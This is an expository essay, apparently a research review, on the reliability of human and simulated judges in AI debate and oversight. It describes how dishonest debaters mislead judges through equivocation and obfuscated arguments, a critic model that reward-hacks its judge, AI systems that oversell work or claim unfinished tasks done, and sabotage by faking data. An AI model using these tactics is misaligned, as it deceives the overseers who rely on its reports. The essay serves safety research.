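One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. "Its displacement" can mean that of the ice alone or of the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. Water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but that total doesn't increase. The debater could use the first meaning when the opponent challenged the increase and the second when the opponent challenged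 the spill. Judges couldn't simply punish vagueness, because honest debaters, who also had only 250 characters per argument, were vague too.

### Cross-examination

The proposed remedy is to save a copy of each debater at the moment they make a claim. The opponent can question that copy later and show the judge the answer. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent is attacking, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

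In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air counts too, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The judge sees whether several copies contradict each other or a copy refuses to answer. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

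The team couldn't save a copy of a person, as it easily could with an AI system, so it devised substitutes. In one, debaters who get an unexpected answer go back to the original claim, agree on what it meant, and replay the debate from there. In another, each debater has a teammate who sees the debate only up to the disputed claim and then answers the question. An early version let a challenger win outright if their own teammate could guess which of two answers came from the less informed person. A reader objected that a debater who expected to lose should always make the challenge, since a blind guess succeeds half the time.

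Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave worked examples rather than measurements. UK AISI still lists replicating the benefit with people as an open problem, and notes that more recent human debate experiments haven't used cross-examination.

Cross-examination also does little about influence that leaves the verdict unchanged. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical version in which one debater reports a probability at every step and the other can ask the judge to check it. Because the judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, a debater can shift each report slightly up or down to convey information about an unrelated question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The paper proposes checking for small deviations that persist over many steps, which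 reduces the opportunity to do this. An opponent rewarded only for wrong verdicts would have no reason to reveal this kind of influence.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments with so many steps, and so few flaws, that neither debater can find the error, even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is false.

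Barnes had already run into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say why.

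A dishonest debater can produce such arguments with a simple recipe. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim, *F*. They pick a related statement *A* that seems about as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. It's the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, because *F* is false. The opponent doesn't know whether *A* is true, so they have to guess which claim to attack. The dishonest debater then splits each claim in two again. To defend a claim *X*, the debater picks another statement *B* that seems about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that *B* implies *X* and that if *B* implies *X*, then *X* is true. In formal logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if *X* is true, both smaller claims are true, and if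 *X* is false, exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) small claims, only one of which is false. An opponent who has to guess at every split has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it.

The judge can't safely reject every long argument in which the opponent alleges a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can make the same allegation against an honest argument. Honest arguments about the physics puzzles were also long, and two had around 30 steps when less than half complete. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to ask.

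As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, so the suspicion is hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

The weakness here is the habit of assuming that an argument is probably sound if a capable opponent can't find a flaw in it. That habit makes sense in most disputes, and I doubt a psychologist's list of biases would have included it.

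*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. One debater breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the other only assigns each a probability. The first debater must then say whether a probability is too high or too low, so a confusing argument alone is no longer enough. Buhl and colleagues note two limitations. The protocol gives useful answers only when small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion, and, unlike cross-examination, it doesn't stop debaters from using a word in two senses. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou have since run the protocol with trained language models, in what they describe as a study of misaligned incentives. UK AISI lists a trial with people as future work.

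### Automated opponents

Reinforcement learning against a simulated judge can try more tricks, much faster, than a few human debaters can. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes training one model to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions, with a language model as the judge. The critic learned to point out real mistakes, but it also learned to use bold type and capital letters, and to insist that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its criticism, it fooled the judge so often that the solver's accuracy collapsed.

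Nobody had told the critic to try capital letters, and the purpose of using an opponent is to find biases like this that nobody has named. But the finding covers only one simulated judge. To learn whether people fall for the same criticisms, researchers would have to show them to people, as Wen and colleagues did with their trained model's answers.

An opponent's success proves that a weakness exists if someone can confirm that the verdict was wrong. It doesn't show how common the weakness is, because the opponent was looking for the worst cases. An opponent's failure is less conclusive; Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that a debate format that withstood every human attack might still fail against a debater with superhuman skill.

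### Comparing quick verdicts with careful ones

Researchers can also give a random sample of items to judges with more time, colleagues and expertise, without showing them the original verdicts. Researchers need a reason to trust the new verdicts more than the originals, but they don't need a theory about what might have gone wrong.

Suppose the two groups disagree on 60 of 500 items. The quick judges accept 45 outputs that the careful team rejects, and reject 15 that it accepts. This imbalance suggests that the quick judges are too lenient, and the researchers can look for what the 45 outputs have in common. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers with experts in much the same way, and only the experts' checks revealed that confident answers contained more errors.

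Adding one resource at a time helps identify the cause of a mistake. If the mistake disappears when the same person has an hour instead of three minutes, haste was probably the cause. If it disappears only when a specialist reads the output, more time for lay judges won't help. The OpenAI team found that debates remained unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. For later experiments, they looked for careful readers who weren't physicists by accepting people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

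More resources don't always mean better verdicts. UK AISI lists as an open question whether extra time helps enough to make up for the smaller number of verdicts. A discussion can correct one person's mistake or spread it to everyone. For questions without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would be cheaper than a panel of experts, but the stronger model may make some of the same mistakes as the weaker judge.

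Comparing judges doesn't reveal mistakes that both groups make. If the careful team is right in all 60 disagreements, the quick judges' error rate is at least 12%, and any shared mistakes would raise it.

The sample will also be small, because three people who spend an hour each on an item use as much time as 60 three-minute verdicts. A weakness that affects one output in 500 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 500, and if it appears only once, nobody will see a pattern. Researchers could improve their chances of finding it by also sampling the outputs that received the highest rewards, because training pushes the model towards those.

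### Estimating what the searches missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate how many faults remain after two people inspect a program independently. It could also be applied to biases.

Suppose one team finds 12 biases in a judge, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's biases. If the teams worked independently and every bias was equally easy to find, the second team probably found about half of all the biases there are. It found 10, so the total would be about 20:

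estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different biases, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen.

With such small numbers, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the lists had 7 biases in common, the estimated total would be about 17, and with 5 it would be 24. Counting the overlap also takes judgment, because one team might write "confident tone" and the other "sounds like an expert", and someone has to decide whether those are the same bias.

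The more serious problem is that some biases are harder to find than others, usually for both teams. Suppose the judge has 40 biases, including 20 that neither team could have noticed. Of the other 20, the first team finds 60% and the second finds 50%. Their lists then contain 12 and 10 biases, with an expected overlap of 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 4 unseen biases, but the true number is 24.

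The estimate can be far too low even when the teams' blind spots are only partial. If each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious biases and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 subtle ones, each team finds 12 on average, and about 8.4 of those are found by both. The estimated total is then about 17, but the actual total is 40.

Teams that read the same psychology papers will have similar blind spots. Two searches that use similar language models probably will too, since the errors of Kohli's nine model judges overlapped heavily. Using different methods, such as data mining for one team and an opponent for the other, should reduce the problem. But if each method is suited to different biases, the two lists may overlap less than lists from independent searches would, and the estimate will be too high. When the teams are similar, it's safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

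A count also gives every bias equal weight, but one unseen bias that a model can trigger in every answer could do more damage than the 16 on the lists.

### Why no search can rule out further biases

A confirmed pattern in the data, a trick that fools the judge, or a mistake caught by a careful team gives developers something specific to fix. Finding nothing is much harder to interpret. It may mean that the judge has no further biases, or that the data didn't include outputs that trigger one, the opponent didn't find a trick that works, or the careful team made the same mistake as the judge. To tell these apart, researchers would need the correct verdict on every kind of output the model might produce, which would make the judge unnecessary.

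The model in training also keeps searching after the researchers stop, and may try far more outputs than any team can inspect. Developers still have to plan for errors in places they haven't identified, even if they repeat their searches during training. Irving's proposed protocol tries to address this problem.

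## Whether results from mathematics carry over to questions without answer keys

Since no search can rule out further biases, a developer may prefer to use an error rate from a field where researchers can measure it. If judges accept 25% of flawed proofs, for example, the developer would infer that the same judges accept about 25% of flawed research plans, or at least not many more. Buhl and colleagues' safety case needs an inference of this kind because its judges would evaluate AI research, much of which has no answer key.

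### What would have to stay the same

The flaws in research plans would have to resemble the flaws in proofs. In the earlier example, judges accepted 75% of proofs that left out a case but only 25% of flawed proofs overall, because four fifths had other flaws, which judges missed 12.5% of the time. Suppose the same judges do exactly as well on research plans, flaw for flaw, but four flawed plans in five leave out something important, such as a rival explanation for the expected result. They would then accept:

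0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 62.5%

The judges haven't become any worse. They just meet more of the flaw they are bad at.

For results from mathematics to carry over, flaws in answers to questions without answer keys would also have to be as easy to detect as flaws in proofs. A proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs, so a patient reader can check each step against the ones before it. But a research plan may fail because of something that isn't written in it. For example, if a plan relies on a test for honesty that mostly measures politeness, rereading the plan won't reveal the problem.

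For results from mathematics to carry over, the judges would need similar skill in both fields, and a former Olympiad contestant may never have run an experiment. Training would also have to put the same pressure on outputs to look convincing in both, but Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that it doesn't. It reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on harder tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check. These are one researcher's impressions from using the systems, not a controlled comparison, but they are consistent with training that penalizes bad work only where somebody can detect it.

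### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In November 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they usually do about a proof. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving build on this distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which concerns plans to have AI systems do most of the research on making later systems safe. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they cannot write down a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, as it probably is when deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a much stronger one. Three of the four people giving this warning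 also worked on the safety case, so they would like debate to work.

The two kinds of task overlap. For example, an AI system that writes code to test another model has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. A reviewer who checks only whether the code runs would miss a bad choice.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Their example is a system that tests whether a model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the test file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the name and behave accordingly. The First Proof referees also met errors that people wouldn't make, but those errors were in the text they were reading, whereas few reviewers would think to check a file name.

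Training tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. In mathematics, a program can counteract this by penalising errors that people miss, but nothing does so where no such program exists.

A further difficulty has no real counterpart in proofs. If every step of a proof is valid, so is the conclusion. Evidence that a model is safe doesn't combine so neatly, because several papers may depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten papers each describe a test that a safe model would certainly pass and an unsafe model would pass half the time, and a new model passes all ten. If the chances were even beforehand and the tests are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe is now about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case an unsafe model would pass every one. An unsafe model's chance of passing is then:

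0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The chance that the model is unsafe becomes 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. A judge could check all ten papers without a mistake and still underestimate the danger by a factor of about 90.

Debate narrows a dispute to one small question, but Bowkis and colleagues think some of these questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Breaking up the problem helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they leave open how often that is true of safety research. They give reasons and examples rather than measured error rates, so their argument suggests that an error rate from mathematics would be too low for safety research, but not by how much.

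### Questions the judge has never met

Wei Dai, who has written about philosophical problems in AI safety, responded to the safety case with a related worry that training might present judges, real or simulated, with questions unlike any they have considered. A person might give a confused answer, or need long philosophical thought to give a good one. A debater might even find a strange argument that works on people much as a jailbreak works on a chatbot.

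Irving broadly agreed. He proposed assuming that people are right most of the time on ordinary questions, and looking for debate methods that report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those. Such a system would decline to answer some questions, and he accepted that it couldn't compete with less careful alternatives if it declined too many important ones.

UK AISI later distinguished the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring to a judge. If the debaters' questions are rare in ordinary life, a judge could answer nearly all ordinary questions correctly but still get most of the questions that decide debates wrong. Developers can at least identify these questions by looking at what the trained debaters ask.

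Irving also suggested formalising parts of a subject. People would check the formal rules on familiar questions and then use them for some of the judging. Dai objected that formal solutions to philosophical problems have often looked good at first and turned out to be flawed. Irving compared such solutions to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in extreme conditions but works over a wide range, and whose limits began to show long before physicists had a replacement. Dai replied that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories hold, and that an AI system restricted to Newtonian physics would do disastrously on some questions, especially against an adversary.

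Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can tell when a question has become too unfamiliar. That seems feasible when debaters move to a new subject, but it would be much harder if they argued about a familiar subject in a strange way.

Simulated judges can fail on unfamiliar questions that people would handle. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how reward models apply what they have learned in 69 cases where the test differed from the training. By default, the models favoured personas that resemble internet text rather than learning to judge whether an answer followed instructions. These models are old by now, but the result is a reason to test separately how well simulated and human judges carry over to new kinds of questions.

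### Reasons to expect some carry-over

The safety case covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that depend on value judgements, so error rates don't need to carry over to every kind of question. Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional bias to matter less on the questions it covers, but they still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning. Tests on proofs could plausibly detect some of these, such as forgetting an unanswered objection or accepting a step because the writer sounds sure of it.

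In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith argues that a lot of safety research looks like normal science, which humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where people evaluate claims mainly by thinking about them. If he is right, a developer should treat the two kinds of research separately, and would have a better case for relying on human judges for ordinary experiments.

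However, that good record is one of whole fields over decades, not of single judges. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light waves travel through a medium called the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually changed their minds. A judge in 1880 would have rewarded the wrong answer, and training requires verdicts immediately, before a field has had time to correct such errors.

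### When expert judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when each of them was right, and to their surprise mostly agreed. Skilled intuition needs an environment with regular cues to what is happening, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues. An experienced fire commander can sense that a building is about to collapse because such buildings show signs that the commander has seen many times.

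Mathematics does well on both conditions. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists mathematicians, physicists and accountants among the professions with real expertise, and reports poor performance by experienced psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Someone who evaluates research plans may wait a year to learn whether a plan worked, and may never hear about the plans they turned down.

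Skill at one task often doesn't carry over to another, even within a profession. Auditors, for example, can be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is the norm. They also describe professionals whose success at one task makes them overconfident about another, so a judge who is good at assessing proofs might be just as confident about research plans but less accurate.

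Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them himself, by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. Training on a judge's verdicts might produce a milder version of this. A judge who favours one kind of plan will see more and more plans of that kind, and may take the increase as a sign that the field is converging on the truth.

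Their conditions apply to quick, intuitive judgements. A judge who works through a debate slowly and checks each claim relies less on intuition, so poor feedback should do less harm. Poor feedback would still matter for the parts of the debate that nobody can check step by step, such as whether an experiment is relevant.

### Predicting one field from the others

Researchers can test directly whether results carry over by hiding the answers in a field where they are known. They measure the same judges in several other fields, use those results to predict the error rate in the hidden field, and record the prediction before looking at the answers. *FindTheFlaws*, which has flawed solutions in five subjects, would be a natural starting point.

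Suppose judges accept 12% of flawed outputs in the first field, 18% in the second, 25% in the third and 33% in the fourth. The average is 22%, and the standard deviation between fields is about 9 percentage points. If error rates across fields follow a bell curve, the 95% range for a fifth field is:

22 ± 3.18 × 9.06 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 22 ± 32

The prediction is therefore anything up to 54%, a range almost too wide to be useful. The multiplier of 3.18 is large because four fields are too few to estimate precisely how much fields differ. Another 10,000 proofs from the same four fields wouldn't help, since the uncertainty comes from the number of fields. With twenty fields and the same spread, the range would still be about 3% to 41%. Real differences may be at least this large. In Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted people did far better on detailed unsafe plans than on the items as a whole.

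If researchers know how often judges miss each kind of flaw and which flaws are common in the new field, they can repeat the calculation that gave 62.5%. This could narrow the range, because that information is more informative than an average. If the calculation predicted the error rate well in several fields, that would be a good sign.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of test questions that are closer to the real problem. The first is tasks that a specialist can judge but a layperson can't, with the specialist supplying the answers. The second is completed research projects whose results the AI system hasn't seen.

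### Questions whose answers arrive later

Some questions that have no answer key today will have one next year. Researchers can record the simulated judges' verdicts now and score them once the answers are known. They can also test the judges on questions whose answers are already known but are too recent to be in the judges' training data.

Such outcomes depend partly on luck, which makes them harder to score than proofs. A plan with a 70% chance of success will fail three times in ten, and a judge who approved it wasn't wrong to do so. Kahneman and Klein describe research by Philip Tetlock in which experts forecast long-term political events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers did. They blame the experts less than the subject, since large historical events are too complex to forecast. To allow for luck, researchers should ask for probabilities and check whether, for example,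 about 70% of the plans rated at 70% succeed.

Replications are one source of delayed answers. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether a published result will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. For 70 findings, people had bet on the outcome in prediction markets. The markets' Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. A simple statistical calculation did about as well as the markets, at 0.216. The markets also overestimated the chance of replication, though the evidence for that was fairly weak (p = 0.084).

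In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many of the 405 questions need a number or a written answer, so guessing would score far below 50%. The specialists were right about 20% of the time, but they knew which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time when they rated an outcome as hardly predictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they rated it as highly predictable.

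This seems to support Irving's idea of declining unfamiliar questions. It also fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people with clear feedback learn the limits of their expertise, since experimental scientists regularly find out that they were wrong. But if accuracy was never below 5%, the most predictable group can have contained at most a fifth of the questions, because a larger share would have pushed overall accuracy above 20%. A system that answered only those would decline most questions. The AI models in the study, which date from 2025, were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated a result. A simulated judge can therefore match people's overall accuracy but lack their ability to identify which questions to decline.

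Results are worse for AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed specialists in language models two research ideas and asked which had performed better in experiments. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes apiece, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 63%. The researchers had also picked a difficult set.

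Each specialist agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 68.75% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The specialists agreed slightly more often than that, so they shared some preferences, but these didn't help them find the better idea. One may have been a preference for mathematical complexity, which often misled them when the more complex idea was the worse one.

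The closest existing test of judging research plans is Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Reviewers had scored research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. Then 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one randomly chosen idea, and a similar group of reviewers scored the finished projects. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score for effectiveness changed as follows:

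| Source of the idea | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI system | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Reviewers' scores were about right on average for human ideas but nearly two points too high for the AI system's. The field, the questions and the type of reviewer were the same, so the error did not carry over even from human ideas to AI ideas. Reviewers were also not good at predicting which individual ideas would succeed, since 'before' scores were only weakly related in most cases to those given after the results were known. The later scores are still opinions, though they come from people who had seen the results.

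None of these studies trained a model to please the judges, so they probably understate the error to expect in training. Waiting for an answer isn't always possible either. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of UK AISI's alignment team, points out that there may be no safe way to learn the outcome for some safety questions. For example, nobody should release a powerful model to find out whether it is dangerous.

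### Synthetic tests

Another group of researchers tests oversight methods in artificial worlds, instead of on real questions, and fixes every answer in advance. Their first world imitates mathematicians working in Lean. It contains a network of made-up theorems, each true or false, with links that show how much a proof of one would help with another. Small neural networks explore these theorems, publish what they find and earn rewards under whatever rules the researchers want to test.

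The networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters, so dozens of training runs take minutes. This let the researchers search about 4,000 sets of rules and find one that solved more target theorems than the rules they had designed by hand. They can also make the network as large as they like to test whether a method that works on small problems fails on big ones.

The results depend on how closely the artificial network resembles real mathematics. Lean's shared library isn't a fair sample because it leaves out duplicate proofs and useless theorems. In a network without useless theorems, rewarding agents for proving anything at all would look sensible. The researchers haven't yet checked whether agents trained in the artificial network would do well when paired with real language models.

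They have also proposed, but not yet tested, a version for debate that defines the truth as whatever the judge would conclude after seeing every possible argument. This version would test whether a short debate reaches the same verdict as an endless one, but not whether human error carries over from mathematics. To study that, the researchers would have to give the artificial judge a bias that leads it away from the fixed truth, and base the size of that bias on experiments with people.

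### What a prediction could establish

Suppose researchers use results from mathematics and programming to predict that judges will accept 20–30% of flawed plans for AI experiments, but the judges accept 55%. A developer would then need to correct the earlier figure before applying it to research plans. Human judgement of research might still be useful, because the gap might come from one common kind of flaw that judges could learn to spot. It would help to know whether the flaws judges missed in the research plans were of the same kinds as those they missed in mathematics and programming.

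If the figure came out at 25%, the developer would have evidence that error rates carry over between those fields, for those judges and for outputs from models with that amount of training. One correct prediction could be luck, particularly if the predicted range was wide. Several correct predictions with narrow ranges would be stronger evidence, especially if the outputs came from models that had trained against the judges.

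Even then, the test would only cover fields where somebody eventually found out the answer. Questions without answer keys aren't a random sample of all questions. They often lack a key because feedback is slow, the evidence is indirect or experts disagree, and each of these also makes people worse at judging the questions.

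## How much systematic error is too much

Even a well-measured error rate is of little use to a developer who doesn't know what rate is acceptable. The debate safety case doesn't specify an acceptable rate. In a May 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving, one of the safety case's authors, suggested making the question more manageable by assuming a limit on human error and designing a form of debate that stays reliable as long as that limit holds.

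### An assumption about unknown errors

Irving assumes that if someone draws a question at random from a distribution μ (mu), the human judge has at most a probability ε (epsilon), the error bound, of getting it wrong. The distribution is in effect a list of every question a judge might face and how often each comes up. Nobody has to know which questions the judge would get wrong. Irving hopes that developers can deal with errors in known places by other means.

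A small error rate ε can be worthless if it is measured over the wrong distribution of questions μ. Suppose human judges err on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet. Trained debaters have a strong incentive to find that 1%, because those are the questions where they can win with bad arguments. If 40% of their queries come from it, the judges will be wrong 40% of the time, even though they are no worse at judging than before.

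More generally, let *r* be the largest factor by which the debaters make any question more common than it is in μ. Then:

judge's error rate in debates ≤ *r* × ε

In the example, *r* is 40. To keep the error rate in debates below 5% with the same *r*, people could be wrong on no more than 0.125% of ordinary questions.

A developer could instead define μ as the questions that trained debaters ask, which are on record. But they would then have to measure human error on some very strange questions, and repeat the measurement whenever further training changed those questions. Irving stresses that the limit is an assumption under either definition.

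Roger Dearnaley, replying to the post, thought human error needed a much more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes the mistakes in a predictable direction. Irving's definition could allow for this if the judge's condition and the wording of the debate counted as part of the question. An ε measured on rested volunteers would then cover only part of μ.

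### Letting one debater overrule the judge

In Irving's protocol, an AI debater called Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and another called Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule that flags certain questions. Whenever the judge gets a flagged question during the debate, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other. The flagged questions can make up at most a share ε of μ.

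Suppose ε is 1% and Alice argues that a training method is safe. Her argument depends on whether tests on small models reveal anything about large ones, and questions of that kind make up 0.2% of μ. Bob flags them all, answers "no" each time, and wins. If Alice instead has six separate lines of evidence, each sufficient on its own and each depending on a different 0.2% of questions, Bob can flag the questions behind only five of them, and Alice wins with the sixth.

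Letting a debater falsify answers can make debate safer. Suppose Alice defends a false statement with an argument that works only because people are wrong about certain questions. If the assumption holds, those questions make up no more than ε of μ, so Bob can flag all of them and supply the right answers. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers and defeat a true statement. A win for Bob therefore shows only that Alice's case was not robust enough, and the developer should treat the statement as unproven.

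If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε fraction of questions. Irving is less sure what happens with real debaters, whose computing power is limited. Bob could protect the judge only from errors that he can find and describe efficiently.

Bob's rule is also far too large to write down, because it has to give a verdict on every possible question. Irving gets around this by using a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. The system saves this copy, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. To find out whether a question is flagged, it asks Cliff, then resets him so that he can't adapt his answers to earlier ones. It can also ask Cliff a random sample of questions from μ and count how many he flags. If the limit is 1% and he flags 50 out of 1,000, he has exceeded it.

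But Cliff has to anticipate the weak points of a debate before it happens. Irving considered building up Cliff's rule as the debate proceeds, but didn't know how. Questions in different branches of a debate can overlap, so the system can't simply split the allowance among them. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem whether the newer prover-estimator debate could include a similar power to block questions that exploit human bias.

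### Whether anyone can measure ε

Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify. Wei Dai asked how experiments could verify this one, since many important questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with.

One of Irving's two answers was to compare ordinary verdicts with those of teams that have more time and expertise. This gives some information about ε but requires knowing μ, which he conceded is hard.

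His other answer was for developers to raise ε, giving Bob more power, until debate stopped producing useful work, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It identifies the most human error the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but it doesn't measure how much error people make. If useful work stops at 2% and the developer settles on 1.5%, the guarantee still fails if people are wrong on 4% of questions.

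A proof in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) supports Dai's objection. They study training in which an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers, and prove that nobody can detect these mistakes from the training record alone, even if it includes every question, answer, reward and internal change to the model. Suppose the same checker is used in two worlds, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The rewards depend only on what the checker accepts, so training proceeds identically in both worlds. An alarm based on the record would therefore go off just as often in the world with no errors.

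The same reasoning applies to a human judge. Even millions of verdicts can't reveal ε on their own. Somebody, such as Irving's better-resourced teams, has to supply evidence about correctness from outside the training process.

### How many arguments would survive

Dai's second objection was that Bob might be too powerful. He illustrated it with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will stop or run forever. No general method can do this for every program, but mathematicians sometimes imagine an oracle, a device that always gives the correct answer.

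Suppose an oracle replaces the human judge, μ covers all programs equally, and the debate is about one program. The oracle's answers relevant to that program concern only a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite them all and stay well below ε. Alice can win only if she proves her case without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving didn't address it in his reply.

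The analogy seems relevant to specialised research. If μ covers all the questions people ordinarily meet, only one in a million might bear on a particular technical claim about neural networks. Bob could overwrite all of those even if ε were only 0.01%, and every argument that depended on the judge would then fail.

Measuring ε within each debate would solve this problem, since Bob could then overwrite only 1% of the answers used in that debate. But the assumption would be much harder to believe, because people would have to be right about nearly every question in every debate, even on subjects that confuse almost everyone. The broader μ is, the easier the assumption is to accept, but the fewer arguments Alice has.

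*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the narrow version for a related purpose. In its set-up, a single AI system carries out a long computation that consults a human judge many times, and then has to convince a checker who can consult the judge only a few times. The computation must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a share ε of the judge's answers change.

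Robustness makes spot checks sufficient. Suppose ε is 1% and the checker asks the judge 300 randomly chosen questions again. If the AI system misreported more than 1% of the judge's answers, the chance that all 300 checks miss the errors is below 5%. If it misreported fewer, robustness means the result is still the same. The number of checks needed depends mainly on ε, not on whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million. The actual protocols are more complicated because the checker must also confirm that the system asked the right questions.

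These checks compare the system's report with what the judge actually says, so they don't detect the judge's own mistakes. Those have to be handled separately, by requiring the conclusion to be robust to them. Chen and colleagues think this requirement is natural when the answers come from people, because a conclusion that a few human errors could overturn wouldn't mean much. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to confirm them all.

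AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one step where a mistake ruins everything after it, such as working out what the original question means. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote. Redundancy would help with random errors, but AISI describes human biases as "highly correlated across time and across different judges", so a majority would often make the same mistake.

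### From an error rate to harm

In Buhl and colleagues' safety case, ε is the share of the trained system's outputs or actions that are wrong, which can be very different from the judge's error rate. If each of 100 judgements has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an argument that needs all of them to be right fails 63% of the time, while one that tolerates several mistakes would hardly ever fail.

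To connect ε to harm, Buhl and colleagues define *Z* as the number of bad actions the system would have to take to cause an unacceptable outcome. In their scenario, an AI agent does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper before the developers reset everything. Bad actions might include faking data or choosing a misleading experiment. Nobody can tell which errors the judge would miss, so in their safety case, they assume that each one does as much damage as possible.

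They give no figures, so take an agent that performs 2,000 actions with an ε of 0.5%. The expected number of bad actions is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10. Suppose successful sabotage needs 30. The risk then depends on how the errors cluster:

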